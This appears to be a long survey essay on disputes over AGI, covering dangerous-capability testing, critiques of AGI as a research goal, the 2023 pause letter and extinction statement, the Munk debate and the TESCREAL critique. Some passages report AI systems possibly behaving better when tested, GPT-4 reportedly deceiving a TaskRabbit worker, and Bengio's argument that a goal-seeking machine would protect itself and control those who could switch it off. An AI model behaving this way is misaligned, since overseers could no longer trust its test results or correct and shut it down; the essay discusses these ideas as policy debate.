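AI companies answer the claim that nobody can test a general system by testing for particular dangers instead of particular uses. Anthropic and OpenAI published such policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. A company lists the abilities it fears most, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and sets a threshold for each. Before a model's release, testers try to get it to do these things. The company promises stronger safeguards if the model reaches a threshold. After the release, the company monitors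 how people use the model.

This avoids part of the problem. If skilled testers try hard and can't get a model to help them make a weapon, the company can conclude that other people probably can't either, without needing a list of the model's uses.

But the company can do this only while the model is too weak to be dangerous. Once a model can help make a weapon, the company has to show that the model will refuse to help or that filters will stop anyone who asks. Whether either safeguard works depends on who is asking and how, and nobody can list all the possible circumstances. The reply is therefore weakest for AGI, which by definition would have most human abilities.

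The tests also miss many harms. A model could give worse medical advice to women than to men, or help an employer dismiss people unfairly, without coming near a threshold for weapons. Companies may test for some of these harms separately, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, are poor guides to real use. Questions leak into the training data, and developers tune their models to score well. The tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. Monitoring can catch others, but often only after they have hurt someone. Safety researchers also worry that a capable model may recognise a test and behave better in it than elsewhere.

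So a company can truthfully report that it looked for certain dangers and didn't find them. That is useful to know, but the developers of the X-ray program can report much more. Gebru and Torres are right about that difference. They go too far in calling current systems "unscoped and thus unsafe", because a lack of proof that a system is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous.

The argument needs an answer to the moral question of whether anyone should use a system before it has been checked for safety. Regulators make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, but they have rarely asked the same of software. A strict rule would have drawbacks, though, because general models can help with tasks so unusual that nobody would build a special program for them. It seems reasonable to demand more proof when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse, and on that principle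 the most powerful systems would need the most proof.

Many safety researchers would agree with much of this. They study the same difficulty under the name distributional shift, which occurs when a system operates in unfamiliar conditions. They treated it as a problem to solve on the way to AGI, while Gebru and Torres saw it as a reason to build something other than AGI.

### A poor guide for research

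The paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. Its sixteen authors include Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face. They ask whether AGI is a good "north-star goal", one that guides a whole field. They decline to define AGI and don't argue that it is impossible. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, observes that many AI researchers already treat AGI as such a goal, openly or not. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think doing so worsens six existing problems, which they call traps.

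| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word for different goals | OpenAI publicly defines AGI by the work it can do, but reportedly agreed with Microsoft to define it by $100 billion in profits |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague ideas produce claims that nobody can refute | Researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to a wider scene |
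| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a moral or political choice as a technical one | A "universal" measure of intelligence leaves out who decided which abilities matter |
| Goal lottery | A goal wins through luck or incentives instead of merit | Researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for | Papers promise "generality" without defining it |
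| Normalized exclusion | People with relevant knowledge or experience have no say | Few universities can afford the computing power to take part |

Generality debt resembles the testing argument, but it concerns researchers' choices more than the safety of a finished product. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count at least eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. For example, a system can be general because it handles many kinds of task, or because it performs well on data it has never seen. These are different goals, and someone who aims simply at "general" intelligence hasn't chosen between them.

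The paper recommends that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them. Computing power, most of which now goes to one approach, could be divided among many. History offers some support for this. For decades researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, while industry invested in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by people. If the field had worked only on expert systems, it would have lost the better idea. The same history might also encourage someone who believes in AGI, since deep learning's supporters were right when most of their colleagues thought they were wrong.

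Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a good definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps. DeepMind's levels of AGI, for example, at least make disagreements about the goal explicit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would still drop the goal, for three reasons. First, people like AGI as a goal because it unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals. Second, the words "intelligence" and "general" will keep attracting hype, however carefully they are defined. Third, people who concentrate on a technology tend to forget whom it is for. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

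That goal is no more specific than AGI, and OpenAI would say it already pursues it. They reply that researchers have established ways to find out whether a tool meets its users' needs, and that the public could settle disagreements about benefit democratically. The paper relies on argument and examples. It doesn't compare laboratories that pursue AGI with those that don't, so it can't show how much the goal of AGI itself damages research. A vague goal isn't always harmful. Doctors disagree about what health is, yet medicine has done well by pursuing thousands of narrower aims, such as lowering blood pressure.

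### AGI as an excuse

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) focuses on who gains when people talk about AGI. It is a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The report's chapter on AGI, *AI's False Gods*, calls it "the argument to end all other arguments" because people can use it to set aside almost any objection.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued that the world should build more data centres despite the harm to the climate, because people aren't organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. The AI Now Institute answers that solving climate change takes political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes. People selling technical fixes for social problems have usually had to explain how the fixes would work. If nobody has to explain how AGI would solve a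 problem, its advocates can promise benefits large enough to outweigh any harm.

The institute also objects to the idea that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, which was a premise of the safety community's case for building it. In the institute's view, this idea gives governments an excuse to treat the race as having its own momentum and to neglect the effects of systems already in use. The promise of AGI also keeps money flowing into ever larger models. Only a few companies have the data and computing power to build such models, so the investment strengthens those companies.

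The goal of AGI also affects who counts as an expert. Nurses have demanded a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought face recognition in schools. If a machine will soon know more than everyone about everything, there seems to be little reason to consult nurses or parents. Talk of AGI transforming work likewise treats workers as people the change will happen to, though they could help decide how it happens.

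A claim can be useful to a company and still be true, so none of this shows that AGI isn't coming. The chapter's evidence is mostly what executives and officials have said and what governments have funded. It doesn't establish that governments would have regulated AI more strictly if nobody had mentioned AGI. One of its historical comparisons is also weak. In the 1980s the US government spent a billion dollars on an AI programme that failed, and the institute notes that it too relied on more computing power and data. But in recent years increases in both have helped to produce much better models.

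The objection to Schmidt's reasoning would hold even if AGI arrived next year. Someone would still have to show that AGI was worth the emissions, and that the people harmed by those emissions would benefit from it.

### Three different stances

Critics of AGI hold at least three different positions. Some think AGI is impossible or mostly hype. Others think nobody should pursue it, whether or not it is possible. Still others would accept advanced AI if the public could control it.

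One AI ethicist can hold several positions on AGI at once. Gebru tells her audience not to believe the hype about superintelligence, and also argues that researchers shouldn't be trying to build AGI. In the same conversation, she proposes that existing agencies make companies disclose their training data, ask people's permission before using their work, and stop exploiting workers. DAIR also urged these measures in its reply to the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The AI Now Institute combines doubts about AGI with demands for public accountability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject AGI as a goal but don't claim it is impossible.

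The claim that AGI is hype has been challenged most since 2025. That year, the AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The institute also reported that 84% thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for it. It endorsed the stronger claim that AI can't create anything and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made.

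By December 2026, general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. It is hard to call a proof that nobody had found before a remix, and if it only recombines known ideas, so do most proofs by human mathematicians. The survey is easier to defend, because it asked about scaling up, and companies have also changed how they train their models. But it is no longer a good reason to expect progress to stop soon. Anyone who still thinks AGI is far away needs to explain which human abilities AI will continue to lack, and why.

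Other forms of the criticism still hold. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* complains that people use the term to inspire awe, much as they once used "AI". No test result can refute that, and the term looks even less useful if experts can't agree whether a very capable model is AGI. Companies can also exaggerate what even an impressive product does. And a model might solve hard problems without being intelligent in the way people are, though it could still replace workers.

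Most of the case against pursuing AGI does not depend on AGI being hype. A system that can do more has more uses to test, so the testing argument gets stronger as models improve. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks AGI is possible and rejects it for that reason. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he argues that AI systems learn to reach their goals in ways nobody specified, which makes them powerful but also unpredictable. He wants companies to build trustworthy tools instead of AGI or superintelligence. Gebru and Torres recommend something similar, although they regard his institute as part of the problem. The north-star argument's complaint about hype loses some force when the technology works, but its case for having many goals, and for letting more people choose them, remains just as strong.

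Public accountability matters more if AGI is possible, since achieving it would concentrate power further, as the AI Now Institute says. But support for accountability depends less on believing that AGI is hype than support for the specific policies does. Gebru's proposals suit companies that sell flawed products and treat workers badly. They would still be useful if one of those companies were about to build a superintelligence, but rules on training data and wages wouldn't stop the company or make the system controllable. Anyone who thinks existing agencies are enough is therefore assuming a limit on how capable AI will become.

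Accountability can also be a reason to accept AGI. A public with real control over AI might vote to build AGI, perhaps in the hope of new medicines. Someone who cares mainly about who decides would have to accept that result, but someone persuaded by the testing argument would still object that nobody had shown the machine to be safe.

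## The open letters of 2023 and the public break

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful. Three months earlier, Grace had described slowing AI as a nearly taboo subject among safety researchers. The letter's signatories included well-known computer scientists, and some of the angriest replies came from AI ethicists.

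### What the March letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Only a few companies were able to train such large models. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and said governments should impose one if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on sale. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested defining "more powerful" by the amount of computation used in training.

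During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Systems built under these protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also said that companies should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, with stronger grounds for confidence when a system could have larger effects.

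The letter's safety condition was much stricter than its six-month deadline. Six months was a minimum, and nobody in 2023 knew how to show beyond reasonable doubt that a model stronger than GPT-4 would be safe. Read literally, the letter asked for something close to a conditional ban on larger models, but the debate that followed was mostly about the six months. The institute left some room for both readings. It expected the wider reforms to take longer than six months, but its "central hope" was that the companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

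The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, among others. Both signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the head of MIRI and three researchers at DeepMind. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Its list of prominent signatories also includes people who study the ethics and politics of technology, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic aren't on the list, and no leading company paused.

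### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter opened with the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in which Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had warned against mistaking fluent text for understanding. They were among the researchers who objected to the use of their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. So was Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had argued that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without coming near human intelligence. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, answered that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors did not believe in human-competitive intelligence, so the footnote was a mistake even by that standard.

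On 31 March, the paper's authors published a joint reply through DAIR (2023). They began by supporting the letter's call for watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic media (machine-generated text, images and sound), and noted that they had proposed similar measures in 2021. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make the big decisions about AI, but they didn't want to leave those decisions to academics either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley's money.

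They then listed three present harms that they said the letter did not address:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few;
- synthetic media reproduce systems of oppression and damage the information people rely on;
- power is collecting in a few hands, which makes society more unequal.

The critics were right about workers and data, since the letter didn't mention the people who filter disturbing material out of AI systems or the artists whose pictures companies use without permission. They were less fair about synthetic media, because the signatories had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and had proposed the same watermarks that the critics praised. On power, the signatories objected to a few executives making decisions for everyone, but proposed little that would make those executives' companies less dominant.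 The day the reply appeared, the Future of Life Institute said it was concerned about harms including discrimination, harm to workers and concentrated economic power, and had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them.

The reply also attacked longtermism, calling it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. It described the institute as a longtermist organisation whose vision of the future includes space colonies, enhanced "posthumans" and trillions of digital people. That may be a reason to distrust the institute's plans, but the case for a pause doesn't depend on it. The letter does not appeal to the interests of distant generations, and someone who expects to lose control of a machine in 2035 can worry about it for the sake of people already alive. The reply's objection to one of the institute's footnotes was stronger. The footnote listed eugenics among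 technologies that society had "hit pause" on because of their potentially catastrophic effects. The reply answered that eugenics has done real harm since the nineteenth century and still does.

Their main objection was to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language leads people to trust what a chatbot produces, and to blame the program instead of the company that sells it. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." This is a good reason to be careful with the word "mind", but it is compatible with thinking that a program can do dangerous things its builders never intended.

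They asked for regulation instead of a pause. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and women whose governments force them to dress a certain way.

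### A disagreement about policy or about framing?

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had criticised the race to build larger models since 2021, yet they rejected a call to interrupt it. Their reply objected to the reasons for the six-month pause and to what would come afterwards, but did not argue that the pause itself would do harm. The signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which everyone enjoyed the benefits of powerful systems, and the institute said it wanted to make "AI and AGI beneficial for humanity". To someone who thinks nobody should try to build AGI, a pause on those terms only delays a project that should be abandoned. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wrote that the race was not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

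If the dispute had been only about wording, the two groups would probably have wanted similar policies. The table compares what they asked for.

| Measure | The March letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Halt training of larger models | Yes, for at least six months | Not requested |
| Identify synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Make companies answer for harm | Yes, through liability | Yes, for whatever their products generate |
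| Show that systems are safe | Outside auditors check agreed protocols | Companies bear the responsibility |
| Disclose training data and model design | Not requested | Yes, by law |
| Protect workers from exploitation | Not requested | Yes |
| Fund technical safety research | Yes, with public money | Not requested |

The proposals don't conflict, so a government could adopt all of them. The demand that systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt even resembles Gebru and Torres's later argument against building systems that nobody can test.

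The reasons some signatories gave also suggest that the groups differed less than their statements did. In the spring of 2023, two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, and 37 answered, 21 of them in interviews (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Respondents worried about misinformation, lost jobs, the environment, concentrated power and "AI colonialism", and much of that list could have come from the ethicists' reply. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators and the public to notice. The sample was small, and people who answer such emails may be unusual,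 but the responses show that someone could share most of the ethicists' worries and still sign.

These signatories mainly wanted the letter to get people's attention and didn't much mind what it said. The ethicists thought the wording would do lasting damage by making the companies' products look more powerful than they were. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a similar view in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety were real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies." Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, objected that hypothetical risks distract from the regulation people need now, a claim that became central to the dispute.

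If the Future of Life Institute had left out the digital minds and asked companies to stop training larger models until they disclosed their data and treated their workers fairly, the ethicists who replied to its letter could probably have signed it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which they had co-written, had already recommended looking for alternatives to ever larger models. The letter's framing therefore mattered a great deal. But the two groups, which could have agreed on most of what to do in 2023, would still have disagreed about when a pause should end. If the pause had happened on the institute's terms and auditors had declared the next model safe after two years, training would have resumed, even if one company owned the model and had built it on other people's work without asking them. The ethicists would have been as unhappy as before. In 2025 the institute went further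 than a pause and called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### The one-sentence statement

The next public warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. More than 350 people signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio, his fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

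The sentence was short enough that people could sign it whether they wanted to ban advanced AI or to build it first. The heads of the three companies could therefore sign it and continue their work, which they could hardly have done with the March letter. The sentence also left out present harms. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the press release, but far fewer people read a press release than a sentence in a headline.

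Critics asked why the signatories kept building something they thought might kill everyone. Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI isn't a tsunami, and that people who are that worried about it could slow its development. Bender thought the warning was a trick. In a tweet that Goudarzi quotes, she compared the "AI bros" to villains in *Scooby-Doo* who invent a monster to keep people away from what they are really doing, which she thought was taking data, wasting energy and spreading bias. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

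Bristow and colleagues collect the main ways that talk of extinction might help an AI company. Such talk makes the product seem powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It can lead to expensive rules that large companies can afford but small competitors can't. It also lets executives call for regulation of some future machine while avoiding questions about copyright and surveillance today. A *Nature* editorial from June 2023, which the AI Now Institute reproduced in part, added that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to have one, which brings in money and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

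These benefits are plausible, but they don't show that the signatories were insincere. Altman's private emails from 2015 suggest that his worry was genuine. Hinton had just left Google, and many other signatories were professors who had no AI company to promote. Meta was also spending heavily on AI and would gain if people thought AI was powerful, but none of its leaders signed, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the danger. A critic could reply that Meta was behind, and that strict rules help whoever is ahead. That may be true, but then the benefit depends on each company's position in the market, so the general claim that talk of doom is good for business is too simple.

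The executives' sincerity matters less than what they did. If they meant what they signed, they were knowingly taking part in a race that could end in extinction. Their best defence was the old argument that someone less careful would otherwise build advanced AI. The pause proposed in the March letter could have tested that argument, because if every key developer had joined, none would have fallen behind. The executives might have doubted that their rivals would keep to a pause, but signing the May statement doesn't show that they tried to arrange one.

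### The Munk debate

Three weeks later, on 22 June 2023, two of the letter's best-known supporters, Tegmark and Bengio, defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat at a sold-out concert hall in Toronto. LeCun opposed it together with Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. (She is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots".) LeCun was helping to build advanced AI and saw no reason to stop, while Mitchell's main concerns were close to the ethicists'. People have described them as an accelerationist and an AI ethicist, which is only roughly right.

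LeCun and Mitchell gave the same answer for almost entirely different reasons. The Hub (2023) published interviews with all four speakers from before the debate. LeCun expected engineers to build machines more intelligent than people step by step, and to make them safe as they had made jet engines safe. He said nobody knew how to do this yet, just as an engineer in 1930 could not have explained how to make a safe turbojet. If making them safe proved impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it." Mitchell thought such machines weren't coming any time soon. She argued that AI systems had no wishes or agency of their own, and that people who believed otherwise were reading human qualities into them. She also called it "great marketing" to say that your product could destroy humanity. She thought AI could spread disinformation and magnify bias, but that society was resilient enough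 to survive this.

Mitchell was reassured by the weakness of AI, while LeCun trusted the skill of the people who would make it powerful. These reasons conflicted, because machines as capable as LeCun expected would remove Mitchell's main reason for calm, and LeCun's plans for controlling a superhuman machine would be irrelevant if Mitchell was right.

One of Mitchell's examples shows how the same facts could support either side. The Future of Life Institute had mentioned a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. Newspapers reported that the model had hired the worker and lied to him. Mitchell found that a person had suggested TaskRabbit and typed everything in, because GPT-4 couldn't use the web. She was right to correct the story, but the limits she described were temporary, because companies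 soon gave their models access to the web and let them act on their own.

Tegmark described three routes to disaster: a machine pursues the wrong goal, a malicious person gives it a terrible one, or people gradually hand over decisions until they no longer control anything. Bengio explained why a machine might resist control without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach if you continue to exist, so a machine with a goal has a reason to protect itself, and then perhaps to control the people who could switch it off. LeCun answered that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and gave the example of orangutans, which are clever but have no interest in ruling other orangutans. This doesn't quite answer Bengio, whose machine would seek power only because it is useful for reaching other goals. LeCun needed to show that engineers could prevent that too. He told The Hub that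 he had a possible solution, but nobody had built it, so he didn't know whether it worked.

LeCun also assumed that people would give up on a machine they couldn't make safe. He cited nuclear-powered cars, which engineers considered in the 1950s and then abandoned. But the danger of a reactor in a car is obvious to its driver, and nobody thought that the first country to have nuclear cars would rule the world.

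Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell, with a swing of three percentage points. The organisers award victory to the side that changes more minds, so the pair won even though most of the audience still agreed with the motion at the end. The voting system failed that evening, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. A swing that small could easily be due to who replied.

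### Was there ever one community to break apart?

By the summer of 2023, journalists were writing about a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety. Bender objected to the word in a blog post that July. In the post's opening, which OODA Loop reproduced, she explained that a schism divides something that was once whole. She didn't think these two groups had ever been one, so in her view treating them as halves of a debate got the history wrong. She saw one group as making noise about fantasies of all-powerful machines and the other as studying the actual harm of automation.

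The history mostly supports her view, since the two groups had different origins, meeting places and donors, and were already at odds by 2016. In 2023 this disagreement among specialists became public, and each group came to see the other as an obstacle.

Bender also rejected the idea of a schism because a schism might be healed, and she saw nothing on the other side worth joining. Bristow and colleagues quote her explanation that wealthy people worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". That may explain why some people find the subject interesting, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. Two groups with separate origins can also still learn from each other.

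Bristow and colleagues take the opposite view. They think the conflict rests largely on stereotypes, and they call the groups "overlapping communities" that want many of the same things. Both groups distrust the companies, want stronger regulation, and fear that mistakes made now will be hard to undo. The real disagreement, in this account, is over how likely AI is to escape human control. It leads to many others, such as how urgent the problem is and whether people who talk about it are acting in good faith. Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept that people share and their particular conceptions of it. People can agree that AI should be safe, as they agree that society should be just, and still have very different ideas of what that means. Someone could therefore reject longtermism without rejecting AI safety as a whole.

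This describes most researchers more fairly than either stereotype does, and it fits the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec well. But the shared purpose that Bristow and colleagues describe is the "responsible development of AI", which presupposes an answer to the question that divides people most, whether advanced AI should be built at all. Someone who thinks nobody should develop AGI doesn't share that aim. The two groups can campaign together for audits and liability without settling this question, but they will probably fall out again when a company asks for permission to build the next system.

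Bristow and colleagues mention one concession that might make cooperation easier. Some ethicists want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety researchers could admit this without changing their view of the danger, though it would be more awkward for those paid by an AI company.

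## The claim that AI safety and acceleration share one ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in their *First Monday* paper that AI safety and the race to build AGI grew out of the same group of movements, whose members want much the same future. An admission that talk of extinction helps AI companies would therefore not satisfy Gebru and Torres. If they are right, an ethicist who joins safety researchers in calling for a pause is helping people who intend to build a superintelligence later.

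### The seven movements

Gebru and Torres call the group TESCREAL, after the initials of its seven movements. Torres, a former longtermist, told Truthdig that they invented the acronym to save space, because listing several movements for each person they mentioned was making the paper unmanageable. Several of the movements look forward to "posthumans", successors to humanity with far greater abilities, who might live as software. The table draws mainly on Globaia's summary of the paper.

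| Movement | Central belief | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go far beyond the present limits of the human body and mind | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and an organised movement followed in the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 |
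| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will surpass people and abruptly transform the world | Ray Kurzweil wrote a bestseller about it in 2005 |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and sentient machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a manifesto in 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and make better decisions | Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 |
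| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority | Philosophers at Oxford developed it in the late 2010s |

The same people turn up in several of these movements. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later helped found longtermism. For years his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian before he founded LessWrong. Goertzel, the best-known modern cosmist, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". These connections are well documented, and a full history of AI safety would have to mention transhumanism.

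### The link to eugenics

Gebru and Torres trace the group back to eugenics. In Torres's account, eugenics came in two waves. In the first, eugenicists wanted people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and everyone else to have fewer, so any change would take generations. The second began with genetic engineering in the 1970s, which promised to change people directly. Huxley is the main link to transhumanism, since he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", in which individuals would choose their own enhancements, but expects that in practice it would restrict people's freedom too.

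The link is strong for transhumanism and weaker for the later movements. Gebru said in the same conversation that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism need not be transhumanist, though she thought all seven movements shared a habit of trying to maximise something.

The paper therefore also cites more recent attitudes. In 1996 leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on their mailing list. The Centre for Effective Altruism later tested a system that scored people partly on IQ and gave low marks to those working on poverty or climate change. These examples would be troubling whatever Huxley had believed. DAIR goes further and blames such attitudes for AI systems that harm marginalised groups. That claim needs separate evidence, because people can build a discriminatory system without any interest in posthumans. The Kansas City police, for example, weren't pursuing AGI when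 they brought in their computer in the 1960s.

### Why Torres distrusts calls for a pause

The part of the thesis that bears on building AGI has three steps:

1. Safety researchers and accelerationists want the same posthuman future, and both expect a superintelligence to bring it about.
2. They disagree only about how to get there, because they differ on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.
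3. Therefore a safety researcher who asks for a pause will support building once alignment seems solved.

Torres has held this view consistently. DAIR quotes an article in which Torres called the futures imagined by effective altruists and accelerationists "more or less identical". In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres compares the two groups' quarrel to a vicious family dispute. According to Häggström, Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, so solving alignment would not make it acceptable to Torres.

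Longtermist arithmetic helps explain why Torres thinks both sides are dangerous. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the accessible universe in the future. If so, raising the chance that they exist by one in 10^40 would be worth 10^18 lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Someone who reasons like this could dismiss almost any present harm as small, whether they want to build AGI or prevent it from killing everyone.

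But the same arithmetic counts against the second step. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with its value spread evenly. A 30-year delay would lose only 3 parts in 100 million of that value, so a longtermist should accept the delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than that. Even someone who put the danger at 1% should wait if safety researchers could use the time to remove a tiny part of that danger. An accelerationist must therefore think that waiting wouldn't make AI safer, or else care more about people who would die before its benefits arrived.

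The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen seems to care about people whom AI could help. Ozy Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Andreessen thinks anyone who pushes for delay has the blood of starving people and sick children on their hands. Andreessen also calls himself a TESCREAList, as Ethan Zuckerman reported in Prospect. So even people who accept the label can disagree about more than the odds of disaster.

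### What Yudkowsky and Soares want

In October 2025 Torres applied the argument to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt because they expect a superintelligence built any time soon to kill everyone. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres wrote that the two want to build superintelligence "as quickly as possible" but don't think anyone is ready yet.

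The main evidence is a footnote in MIRI (2024), which Torres quotes accurately. MIRI announced that its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It added in the footnote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic," and that it wants people to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely." Torres's conclusion is therefore correct about MIRI, whose leaders would support building such systems if they became convinced it was safe.

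However, MIRI hopes that people will build such systems "someday", and the footnote does not support Torres's phrase "as quickly as possible". That phrase describes much better what Yudkowsky wanted in 2001. At the end of 2024, MIRI reported that research on building such systems without catastrophe had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI also asks every government to stop, which it would be unlikely to do if it were in a hurry to build a superintelligence.

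Torres also alleges that the authors hid their aim and that the reviewers missed it. But MIRI published the footnote on its own website, and Torres quotes a sentence from the book saying that alignment can be solved in principle. At least two reviewers understood the position. Steven Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told readers that the authors want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, but only on a condition. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* describes their proposal as a delay until someone can guarantee alignment. Still, Adler expected people to be surprised that the authors want superintelligence built, and the book's title doesn't prepare them for it.

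Torres's most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care whether our species survives. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman successors. Torres thinks they care only about avoiding final extinction, and quotes several of Yudkowsky's conversations as evidence. In one, Yudkowsky says he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other, though he insists that people don't face this choice. In another, he imagines a happy future of "beings of light" and suggests clearing the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park.

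These remarks are good evidence that Yudkowsky would accept the replacement of humanity by minds he considered better. They are much weaker evidence that he plans to get rid of anyone. In the conversation about the park, he also sees a case for letting people choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains, and clearing people off the Earth could mean that they move elsewhere. Torres quotes nothing comparable from Soares. (Whether a posthuman future would be good is a separate question.)

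Torres still agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to do now. Torres doesn't think superintelligence is close, but thinks an uncontrollable one would probably kill everyone and wants people to stop trying to build one. Torres wants the ban to be permanent, arguing that nobody could keep a superintelligence under control for long, while MIRI would eventually lift it.

The two bans would have the same effect until someone claimed to have solved alignment. MIRI's supporters would then need to decide who was qualified to check the claim. Torres's distrust would be most reasonable if they chose the company that wanted to build the AI.

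### What the critics accept and reject

Brennan grants that the acronym can help outsiders understand Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech, which Americans take for granted.

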